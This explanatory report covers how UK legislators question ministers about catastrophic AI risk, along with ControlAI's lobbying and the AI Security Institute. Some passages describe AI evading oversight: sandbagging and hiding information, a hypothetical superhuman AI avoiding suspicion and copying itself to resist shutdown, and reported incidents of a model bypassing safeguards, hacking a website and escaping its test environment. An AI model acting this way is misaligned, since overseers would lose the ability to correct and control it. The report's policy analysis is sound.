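# Parliamentary scrutiny of AI safety: how legislators question ministers about catastrophic risk, and what follows

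## What can a parliament ask of ministers, and what is it asking about?

Members of parliament and peers scrutinise AI safety by questioning ministers about artificial intelligence that could cause mass harm or escape human control. They have no special procedures for this, so they use the questions, debates, committee hearings and bills that they use for hospitals or defence, and the answers go into the public record. The United Kingdom has built up a long record of such scrutiny since 2023.

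An exchange in the House of Lords on 26 January 2026 is typical. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to "regulate the development of superintelligent AI". Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister from his own party, replied that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". She said the AI Security Institute was helping the government to identify emerging risks, and its findings would inform the work of existing regulators. She gave no plans to regulate development, an omission the rules of the House allow. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces the whole exchange from Hansard, the official record.

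### The duty to answer, and its limits

Ministerial accountability is the duty of ministers to explain and defend their policies to parliament. In the foreword to its *Guide to Parliamentary Work* for civil servants, updated in November 2024, the government says it aims to preserve the right of MPs and peers to hold it to account. Ministers must respond, and they must not knowingly mislead. Members cannot change a policy by asking about it, but the answer is a dated statement under a minister's name that other members can quote later.

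To force the government to act, a parliament must vote on the text of a law. Of the procedures below, only amendments and private members' bills allow such a vote.

| Procedure | Who starts it | When the minister replies | Vote? | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Any MP or peer | Commons: about seven days, or a named day. Lords: about two weeks | No | A published answer, however thin |
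| Oral question | An MP who wins a ballot, or a peer who gets a slot | In the chamber, on the day | No | A spoken reply, then follow-ups |
| Urgent question | An MP, if the Speaker agrees | The same day | No | A minister in the chamber that day |
| Prime Minister's Questions | MPs who win a ballot, and party leaders | On the spot, on Wednesdays | No | A reply from the prime minister or a deputy |
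| Question for short debate | A peer | At the end of the debate | No | A closing speech |
| Westminster Hall debate | An MP, sometimes after a public petition | At the end of the debate | No | A closing speech |
| Select committee inquiry | The committee | At a hearing, then in writing, normally within two months of the report | Only inside the committee, on its report | A written response, with no duty to accept anything |
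| Liaison Committee session | The chairs of select committees | At the hearing, usually three times a year | No | Nothing formally; prime ministers attend by convention |
| Amendment to a bill | Any MP or peer, while a suitable bill is passing | In the debate on the amendment | Yes | A change in the law, if both Houses agree |
| Private member's bill | An MP or peer who is not a minister | In the debates on the bill | Yes | A new law, if both Houses pass it |

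Written questions take the least effort of these and are by far the most common. A member submits the question to the Table Office, whose clerks check it against the rules and send it to a department. Civil servants draft the reply, and parliament publishes both. The Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021) says that the department usually has three to ten working days to reply, and that MPs in the 2019–21 parliament asked more than 300 such questions per sitting day. The Commons has two kinds, ordinary and "named day" questions. UK Parliament's *Written answers* explains that an ordinary question should be answered within seven days by convention, but no rule sets a deadline. For a named day question, the MP picks the date, giving at least two days' notice, and may table no more than five in a day. That date is binding, because under the standing order published by UK Parliament (2022)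 the minister "shall cause an answer to be given" on it.

The Lords is slower. A peer may table up to six written questions a day, according to *Written Questions*, a guide on the politics.co.uk site, and answers normally come within two weeks, though a department may send a holding reply first. One question about the risks of superintelligent AI, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was tabled on 3 December 2025 and answered on 17 December. The government can also decline to gather information if doing so would cost more than the "disproportionate cost threshold" described in the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*.

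Getting an oral question in the Commons is largely luck. A random ballot, the "shuffle", decides whose questions appear on the order paper. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary questions*, the first 25 names drawn for a one-hour session get a full question, and the first ten in a separate list get a topical one, which needs no subject in advance. If time runs out, the remaining printed questions receive written answers that day, but MPs who lose the ballot get no answer. One MP told the Commons Procedure Committee in June 2026 that about 95% of their applications failed. The same MP, in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), described written questions as the surer way to get a minister on the record and a way to find out beforehand what the minister was likely to say aloud.

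Oral questions in the Lords are for information only. The standing order in force in October 2025 rules out debate and confines follow-up questions to the original subject (UK Parliament, 2025). Under the 2017 edition of the Lords *Companion*, a question should allow a first reply of no more than 75 words, and each question gets seven or eight minutes in all, though the House may have changed these timings since. Baroness Lloyd's opening reply to Lord Hunt ran to 93 words. Five other peers then asked questions, but each had only one attempt.

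MPs can use an urgent question to respond to sudden events. An MP applies, and if the Speaker selects the question, a minister must reply that day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The party managers of the two Houses can agree to have the answer repeated in the Lords, under a rule in chapter 6 of the House of Lords *Companion*. Prime Minister's Questions is even quicker but less useful for detail, because it lasts about half an hour each sitting Wednesday, most MPs who are called get one question, and AI competes for time with everything else in the week's news.

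Two kinds of debate give members more time. One is the Lords' question for short debate, which lasts at most an hour and a half. Under rules the House adopted in 2011, a peer may have only one such question waiting at a time, and it drops off the list after six months (Parallel Parliament, 2011). Two of these debates within a month were about catastrophic AI risk. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked in Grand Committee, where peers debate away from the chamber and never vote, how the government would keep advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked in the chamber about an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

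The Commons counterpart is a debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating room for MPs. A minister speaks last, and MPs cannot call a vote on the topic. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened one on 10 December 2025 with the motion "That this House has considered AI safety", which commits nobody to a position or action. Backbenchers got three minutes each, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). A public petition with 100,000 signatures also becomes eligible for such a debate.

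Select committees, cross-party groups that take evidence and publish recommendations, can question a minister for much longer. On 25 February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, put questions 99 to 111 of its inquiry to the AI minister Kanishka Narayan alone, according to the transcript *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). A committee can summon private citizens but cannot itself order an MP or peer to attend, so it relies on ministers accepting its invitation, which they nearly always do.

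The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees, is the only committee that regularly questions the prime minister. Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)* lists the letters that prime ministers send afterwards on matters arising from the hearing, such as the one dated 13 April 2026 that followed the session of 23 March. AI safety reached the committee's sessions with the prime minister on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his remarks.

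Amendments and private member's bills are the only items in the table that could bind a developer. Members can table an amendment only when there is a government bill on a related subject, and they often do so just to get a reply from a minister, then withdraw it. A private member's bill doesn't depend on a government bill, but the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and few such bills become law.

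### What the terms mean in parliament

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass casualties, the collapse of essential systems or human extinction. Members more often say "AI safety", which is a broader term. Mohamed defined it narrowly for his December debate, as the possibility that AI directly harms or kills people through weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or an escape from human control. Within the hour, other MPs were raising mental health advice from chatbots, sign language translation and gender bias. These are all fair subjects, but a minister closing such a debate can talk at length about AI harm without addressing catastrophic risk.

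Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The fullest account given to peers is a House of Lords Library briefing for Lord Fairfax's debate, which draws on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 and describes two routes to it. In the passive route, people stop overseeing a system properly because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competitors have already handed the same work to machines. In the active route, the system itself undermines oversight. Someone may have designed it to, or it may be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. A misaligned system could hide information from its overseers, or underperform on a test so that they underrate its abilities, which is called sandbagging.

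The Library told peers that experts thought current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, AI would do so. The first claim now looks dated. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, as AFP recounted the following month in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, published in The Straits Times. The incident was a failure of control, though far short of an irreversible loss of it.

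Superintelligence is AI that would surpass human ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The Library described a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in *all* cognitive tasks, and Mohamed's definition requires AI to significantly exceed the upper limit of human ability in every domain. This variation matters because it lets ministers talk about definitions instead of policy. Baroness Lloyd began her January reply with the dispute over definitions. Yet six weeks earlier, in her written answer of 17 December, she had acknowledged the same uncertainty and added that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

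The term "frontier AI" is less contested. It means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as companies release better ones. Labour's 2024 manifesto referred to the same models without using the term when it promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

### The two supports of most ministerial answers

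Baroness Lloyd's reply leaned on a testing body and on existing regulators, and most ministerial answers on catastrophic risk do likewise.

The testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it as the AI Safety Institute during the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Labour renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and fund research into aligning AI systems with human intentions. They also work on ways to keep AI systems under control, such as using an AI monitor to flag suspicious behaviour for a human to audit.

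AISI is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Press reports tend to obscure this. AFP, for example, wrote in October 2026 that the institute "tests the most powerful AI models before they are released", but it can do so only if the developer agrees. Mohamed told MPs that it relied on companies' good will. In January 2025 the government said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing and would consult on legislation. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister was still asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

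Under regulation at the point of use, existing regulators govern AI where someone applies it rather than where a company develops it. For example, a manufacturer selling software that reads hospital scans answers to the medicines regulator, and a firm that feeds customer records into a chatbot answers to the Information Commissioner. The Conservative white paper of 2023 established this approach, giving regulators principles to apply but proposing no new statute, and Labour ministers have kept to it. Baroness Lloyd argued that "the vast majority" of AI should be regulated this way because it is a general-purpose technology with many applications.

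This argument is sensible for harms that depend on the setting. A biased recruitment tool and a faulty diagnostic tool need different expertise, which sector regulators have. The argument works much less well for loss of control, where the danger lies in what the model can do, wherever anyone uses it. The OpenAI model that hacked the Australian website was still in training and had no point of use. Lord Hunt asked about development, but the answer he got was about use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body whose proposals the Library summarised for peers, wants legislation to cover design and development, with compulsory testing before deployment and powers for regulators to intervene.

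Ministers leave themselves room not to legislate. On 3 February 2026 the government told the Lords that it would "legislate where necessary", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that Narayan used nearly the same words on 12 October about defending the country against attacks that use AI. Neither statement named a bill or a date.

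### Which department answers

Every question goes to a department, and the department responsible for AI safety changed in summer 2026. Until then it was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in 2023. Liz Kendall ran it as secretary of state, and Narayan handled AI as a junior minister. Baroness Lloyd, who also held a post at the Department for Business and Trade, answered questions in the Lords.

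Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT the same day. Its official page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, now records that it "existed until 2026". The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, divides up the work:

- The Cabinet Office takes AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI. A new AI Taskforce sits beside the prime minister in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.
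- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is the old business department renamed, takes science and innovation. Official pages shorten it to both DBIST and BIST.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport takes telecoms and online safety.

Narayan became minister of state for artificial intelligence and the first holder of an AI brief to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He holds the post jointly across the Cabinet Office and the business department, and the government published his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), under both departments' names. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, criticised the break-up, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble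 risk UK tech ambition?*.

Parliament changed to match, and the Commons committee that had shadowed DSIT is now called the Science and Technology Committee. Its page *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a letter about the reorganisation from the ministers in charge of the three departments, dated 8 September, and a hearing a week later with six outside witnesses and no ministers. But at the end of November, the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed AISI as part of the abolished department.

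The fact sheet does not mention AI regulation by name. It assigns "AI strategy" to the Cabinet Office, and that might include the rules for frontier developers. *The fall of DSIT*, in the trade publication Verdict, puts AI regulation with the business department. A member can confidently address questions about AISI's tests to the Cabinet Office, but it is less clear which department should answer a question like Lord Hunt's about regulating development.

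## Who raises catastrophic AI risk in parliament, and why?

### The 2023 hearing and the early questions

The Commons Science and Technology Committee began public hearings on the governance of AI on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and three years before Lord Hunt asked about regulating superintelligence. The chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, had asked ChatGPT to suggest three questions for the inquiry, and it produced one on ethics, one on jobs and one on balancing innovation against harm. Committee members started with similar concerns. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked about biased data and a wrongful arrest in America, and her colleague Graham Stringer asked whether AI should help decide which prisoners get parole.

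The witnesses, rather than the MPs, brought up extinction. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there, had already used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in their written evidence. When the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked what risks AI posed to the people who used or encountered it, Cohen said that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, namely that "it could kill everyone".

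He reasoned from how developers train AI, which he compared to training a dog with treats. The dog obeys to get a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard it will help itself. A bear in the woods would probably take a bag of treats by force. Similarly, an AI trained to seek positive feedback, once it was much smarter than people, could get the most feedback by seizing control of its source. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for humans.

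Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired parliament's all-party group on AI, asked whether someone could pull the plug on such a system. Cohen replied that a system that clever would avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario "unrealistic" and moved on. Another Conservative, Aaron Bell, said it reminded him of the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN would destroy the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at the CERN worry and dismissed it, while the worry about AI had not been dismissed after closer inspection. That was a fair reply to the comparison, but in 2023 the case still rested on theory about how such algorithms would behave, since no existing system could do what Cohen described.

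Cohen proposed rules only for agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, which would leave most of the valuable uses of AI legal. Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said. He saw some hope in the record on nuclear weapons, if countries came to regard advanced AI as comparably dangerous. The Independent's *'Superhuman AI' could cause human extinction, MPs told* left out that condition and reported that the researchers wanted AI regulated in the same way as nuclear weapons.

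The exchanges in the Commons chamber on 3 May 2023 were much milder. Tim Loughton, a Conservative, asked Chloe Smith, then standing in as science secretary, how she would regulate AI. He compared it to genetic engineering and worried about fraud, impersonation and the Chinese government. Smith promised an approach that would be "proportionate, pro-innovative and adaptable". Neither mentioned extinction or loss of control in the exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023). In the same session, Labour's Darren Jones asked about faked videos during elections. Clark asked whether Britain should take the lead on international standards, and Smith said yes. The Independent's *MPs raise concerns about AI 'explosion'* mentioned as background that Elon Musk and other technologists had called for a pause in AI development because of the risk to humanity.

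On 24 July 2023 Lord Ravensdale opened a House of Lords debate on the development, risks and regulation of advanced AI, in which the Bishop of Oxford took part, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023). Both later became supporters of ControlAI, the group that now campaigns hardest on the subject in parliament, but ControlAI only began briefing members more than a year after the debate.

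### The members who press it now

Since 2025, a recognisable group of members has repeatedly raised catastrophic AI risk. They come from different parties and use similar terms, but their demands vary.

| Member | House and party | What the member has pressed for |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax of Cameron | Lords, Conservative | Public recognition that superintelligence threatens extinction, a ban on developing it in the UK, and an international ban |
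| Lord Hunt of Kings Heath | Lords, Labour | Safeguards built into development, and an international moratorium |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Lords, Liberal Democrat | Ethical rules settled before the technology arrives, and binding regulation of the most powerful systems |
| Baroness Berger | Lords, Labour | Formal recognition of superintelligence as a national and global security threat, with guardrails, and investment in British AI |
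| Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee | Lords, non-affiliated | Recognition of extinction risk as a national security priority, and British leadership towards a ban |
| Iqbal Mohamed | Commons, independent | Attention to AI that could directly kill people, and to AISI's reliance on companies' good will |
| Alex Sobel | Commons, Labour | A power for ministers to shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency |

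Several of the members who raise catastrophic AI risk were interested in the subject long before the recent debates. Lord Fairfax told peers that he first spoke about it in his twenties, as a hereditary peer who had just read the book *The Silicon Idol*, and that he had raised it again two years before his January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament). Lord Clement-Jones recalled that the Lords committee on AI had recommended the "Warnock approach" eight years earlier. This is named after Baroness Warnock, whose committee on embryo research proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Lord Clement-Jones began by declaring that the law firm DLA Piper pays him as a consultant on AI regulation (Parallel Parliament).

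Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, came to AI risk through his work on nuclear weapons. The defence think tank RUSI published his paper *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* in 2026, as he retired from the Lords. In it he argued that a nuclear weapon is at least an instrument, which cannot improve or copy itself or resist being shut down. He wanted Britain to ban superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states to ban it globally. The nuclear analogy works well for the scale of the danger but less well for enforcement, because states agreed limits on nuclear weapons that already existed and that inspectors could count.

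Of the group, Baroness Berger is the most prominent outside parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes her as leading the campaign for this recognition. In the House of Lords, she asked the government on 3 February 2026 when it expected superintelligence to be developed. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). In her follow-up, she put this much more firmly than he had, thanking him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within the next couple of years (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*).

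### What sets off the questions

Ministers can dismiss a campaigner's warning more easily than one from MI5. In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, the agency's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said that MI5 needed to look at potential future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that he was on the whole a tech optimist and was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

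Lord Fairfax included McCallum's words in the text of his question for January 2026, so any minister replying had to address them. In his speech he moved quickly from MI5 to human extinction, which McCallum had not mentioned. McCallum's warning is good evidence that the security services take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but it is not evidence of how likely the worst outcomes are.

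Members also quote AISI's publications. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that some of the capabilities an AI would need to evade human control were improving. A month later Lord Hunt read peers the institute's warning that unintended behaviour could, in a worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Quoting AISI to ministers is effective because they usually cite it themselves to show that they are managing the risk.

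Open letters give members respected names to cite. One from 2023 stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Both Fairfax and his fellow Conservative Lord Goldsmith quoted it in January 2026. Goldsmith called it recent, though it was more than two and a half years old. A second letter, from 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Foster told the Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it. Lord Browne was one of the signatories. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, from December 2025,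 called for a bill making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. The Labour parliamentarian who wrote it also appears to have signed the second letter.

Members also raise catastrophic risk in response to recent news. In his speech of 29 January, Lord Hunt drew on an essay that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had just published, and on a remark at Davos by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that he would favour a pause if everyone else joined in. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Baroness Berger complained to Ahmed that she had to scroll a long way down the news to find the story.

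### How ControlAI wins supporters

ControlAI is a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In Westminster, it writes to members without prior contact, meets them to explain the risk, and asks them to add their names to a short public statement. Two staff usually attend each meeting. Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who delivered most of the briefings, has published two accounts of them.

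*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025. By then, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about a third were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) runs to February 2026 and records more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, including 14 with staff only, and the rest were follow-ups.

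The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. When García Martínez showed the draft statement to several staffers and MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The campaign then grew steadily, one briefing at a time, to 40 or 50 names. After that it got easier, because supporters introduced their colleagues and members could see people they trusted on the list. Constituents also sent emails through a tool on ControlAI's website. After one member interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, García Martínez began bringing up practical next steps earlier in her briefings.

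The wording of the statement probably helped too. The version in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three parts: experts and company bosses have called extinction risk a global priority, specialised AI is useful while superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and the UK should deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban. The promise comes from Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party policy. García Martínez explains that the case for prohibition comes later, once members understand the issue better. We therefore can't tell from a signature whether the member wants superintelligence banned.

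By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. They also report that about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, and that only about three staff worked on British parliamentary advocacy. Both authors belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they declare. They got much of their data from ControlAI, so the paper isn't an independent check.

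These numbers describe members, not public opinion. Ahmed wrote in July 2026 that public support was high, but he named no poll, and readers can't judge the claim without knowing the poll's question, sponsor and date.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by Andrea Miotti, also says the group's work "led to" two debates in the House of Lords. ControlAI's page on its British work says it advises members on debates, legislation and amendments, including Sobel's. ControlAI has also drafted a bill and is looking for a member to introduce it.

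Hansard supports much of this. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech". Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened his own debate by thanking the group for supporting him, and Baroness Foster thanked it too when she spoke. But the group's connections extend beyond the members who thanked it. Of the first eight speakers in Fairfax's debate, only Fairfax mentioned ControlAI, yet six were on its list of supporters in May 2026 (some may have signed after the debate).

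The speeches also occasionally overlap in wording. On 8 January Lord Goldsmith warned against being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and on 29 January Baroness Foster warned against being caught "scrambling with retroactive fixes". Both support ControlAI and may have used a shared briefing, or Foster may have remembered Goldsmith's phrase, since he spoke immediately after her in the earlier debate.

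### Is this just one organisation's lobbying?

ControlAI's influence partly explains the volume and phrasing of parliament's scrutiny of superintelligence since late 2025, and a sceptical minister could conclude that the concern is really the group's own, repeated by members it has briefed. The peers who opened both January debates had the group's help, and the demand to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat closely follows its statement. But García Martínez herself also points to harms such as sexualised deepfakes, which had become hard to ignore, and to the pace of AI development, which had made the issue feel immediate.

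The concern predates ControlAI's briefings, so the objection doesn't explain where it came from. Cohen and Osborne gave their evidence almost two years before the briefings began. Lord Ravensdale's debate and the government's own AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where ministers signed a declaration acknowledging the risk of losing control, both came before the briefings. There is also no sign that ControlAI contributed to MI5's warning or AISI's findings.

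Outside briefing is also normal. MPs and peers have small offices and cover every subject, so they rely on whoever will explain things to them. In Fairfax's debate, Baroness Browning read out passages from an Institution of Engineering and Technology briefing. In Hunt's, the Labour peer Lord Stevenson thanked a research centre at Glasgow University, as Parallel Parliament records. On the day Cohen and Osborne addressed the Commons committee, Lord Clement-Jones chaired a roundtable on AI ethics for an all-party group, an informal body of members interested in a subject. The opening speakers came from the Alan Turing Institute, a consultancy, the British Computer Society and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, according to Policy Connect's *AI and Ethics Evidence Session 1*. techUK also gave evidence to the committee that day. Four weeks later the same inquiry heard from Google, BT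 and Microsoft, as shown in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February.

Industry has far better access to ministers. Using government transparency records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, against about one for ControlAI. At DSIT, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. They concede that the comparison with ControlAI is not like for like, since the group concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that ControlAI has prevented the companies from being heard.

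The cross-party support rules out a partisan motive, but it doesn't show that members took up the issue independently of the campaign. The supporters include John McDonnell on the Labour left, Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right, Greens, Liberal Democrats, Scottish and Welsh nationalists, bishops and Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI. A campaign that approaches every party will gain cross-party support if its pitch works, and García Martínez found that a member's party made little difference to how a meeting went.

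Better evidence against the objection comes from three members who were not on ControlAI's list and took their own positions. In Lord Hunt's debate, the crossbencher Lord Tarassenko said that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether to compel companies to open their models to AISI. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president, and wanted companies to report and audit their use of AI in the meantime. Lord Stevenson hoped that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. He worried about who would regulate it, because Ofcom, the regulator for online services, was already struggling with its existing duties.

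Others, including some of the group's supporters, put nearer dangers first. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who has signed the statement, used most of her time in Fairfax's debate to attack the state's dependence on American technology firms, citing a £240 million defence contract awarded to Palantir that week. Dawn Butler, who asked about bias in 2023, has also signed it. The Green peer Baroness Bennett, who has not signed, said there was a great deal of hype around human-level AI. She asked instead what would happen to services that relied on AI if Britain had a power cut like the one in Berlin that had left 45,000 households without electricity.

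## What do ministers commit to in written answers?

On 24 October 2025, Baroness Eaton, a Conservative peer, tabled a question asking whether the government had carried out a risk assessment of what superintelligent AI could do to national security. Eight days earlier, the head of MI5 had warned that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. Baroness Lloyd replied two weeks later in five sentences, without saying whether the government had carried out an assessment.

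In many written answers on catastrophic risk, as in this one, ministers agree that the risk is serious and describe the work of the AI Security Institute. In the eight answers compared below, they made no commitment that a member could later check.

### One question from tabling to publication

Parallel Parliament lists House of Lords written question HL11310 under Baroness Eaton's name. It went to DSIT, the department then responsible for AI. In a March 2025 answer headed *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a minister had explained how the department handles written questions. Staff draft a reply, for which they may use AI software, policy officials review it for "accuracy and consistency with government policy", and a minister signs it off. Parliament published the reply to Baroness Eaton on 7 November.

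Baroness Lloyd wrote in her first two sentences that AI's increasing capabilities might create new dangers and that, although there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". Her other three sentences were about AISI, which gathers evidence on emerging risks such as chemical and biological weapons, fraud and loss of control, and works with experts and companies to assess them.

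An institute can gather evidence on AI risks without assessing superintelligence as a threat to national security, and the text in Parallel Parliament doesn't show whether this one has done so.

Baroness Lloyd could probably have said more. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, had told an MP about the government's Chronic Risk Analysis, which was published that June and covers AI among other long-term dangers. Clark didn't mention superintelligence in her answer, and Baroness Lloyd could have said whether the analysis mentions it.

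On 25 February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied to a question from Iqbal Mohamed about whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious emergencies, would include loss of control. Jarvis didn't say whether it would, but according to Parallel Parliament, he disclosed that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which covered national security and included loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't say when these scenarios were added, so we can't tell whether Baroness Lloyd could have answered "yes" in November. None of the DSIT answers in the comparison below mentions the register.

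### Eight answers side by side

| Question | Asked and answered | Days | What the member asked | What the minister answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL11310 | 24 October to 7 November 2025 | 14 | Has the government assessed the national security risk of superintelligence? | Baroness Lloyd: the possibility is serious, and AISI is gathering evidence |
| 94824 | 26 November to 3 December 2025 | 7 | What is the department doing to monitor superintelligence and regulate it appropriately? | Narayan: much the same, plus "further steps, where required" |
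| HL12651 | 3 to 17 December 2025 | 14 | What assessment has the government made of the risks of developing superintelligence? | Baroness Lloyd: Narayan's answer of 3 December without its last sentence |
| 98531 | 9 to 17 December 2025 | 8 | Has the secretary of state considered the merits of mitigating risks from AI that may evade control? | Narayan: many experts take the risk seriously, and AISI tracks it and funds research |
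| 114725 | 20 February to 5 March 2026 | 13 | How does the department define loss of control, and do other departments share the definition? | Narayan: AISI's research and funding, and legislation "where needed" |
| 114727 | 20 February to 5 March 2026 | 13 | Is current risk modelling for frontier AI adequate? | Narayan: what AISI is for |
| 128813 | 21 to 28 April 2026 | 7 | What are the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities? | Narayan: regulation at the point of use, and AISI's testing |
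| HL3440 | 11 to 28 September 2026 | 17 | What discussions is the government having with others about international regulation of superintelligence? | Lord Wood of Anfield: regulation at the point of use, AISI's foreign partners, and a network that Britain chairs |

Parliament's records give a due date for each question, which is a better guide to whether a department was late than the number of days it took to answer. For example, an MP tabled a question about an independent AI regulator on 22 July 2025. The answer was due on 1 September, after the summer recess, and DSIT answered that day (UK Parliament, 2025).

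Some of these questions were broad enough to allow a vague reply. An MP who asks what steps a department is taking has little reason to object to a list of AISI's activities, although Narayan's list in December 2025 covered monitoring and left out regulation. The answer that best matched its question was about mitigation. The MP used MI5's phrase "non-human, autonomous AI systems" and asked whether the secretary of state had considered the merits of reducing the risk. Narayan answered most of the question by citing a real example of mitigation, the Alignment Project, a consortium that AISI launched to fund research into making AI systems behave as people intend.

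Members who asked for a judgement got less complete answers. Asked about the adequacy of risk modelling, Narayan said that AISI exists to deepen the government's understanding and make the evaluation of risks more rigorous, but he didn't say whether today's modelling is good enough. The MP who asked in April about independent assessments wanted them done before development. Narayan replied by citing regulation at the point of use and AISI's work on models before deployment, both of which come after the stage the MP had asked about. He didn't say whether compulsory assessments would be a good idea.

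A similar question got a similar answer six months earlier. In October 2025 an MP asked whether the secretary of state would assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing compulsory. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan described AISI's voluntary testing but didn't say whether the secretary of state would make the assessment.

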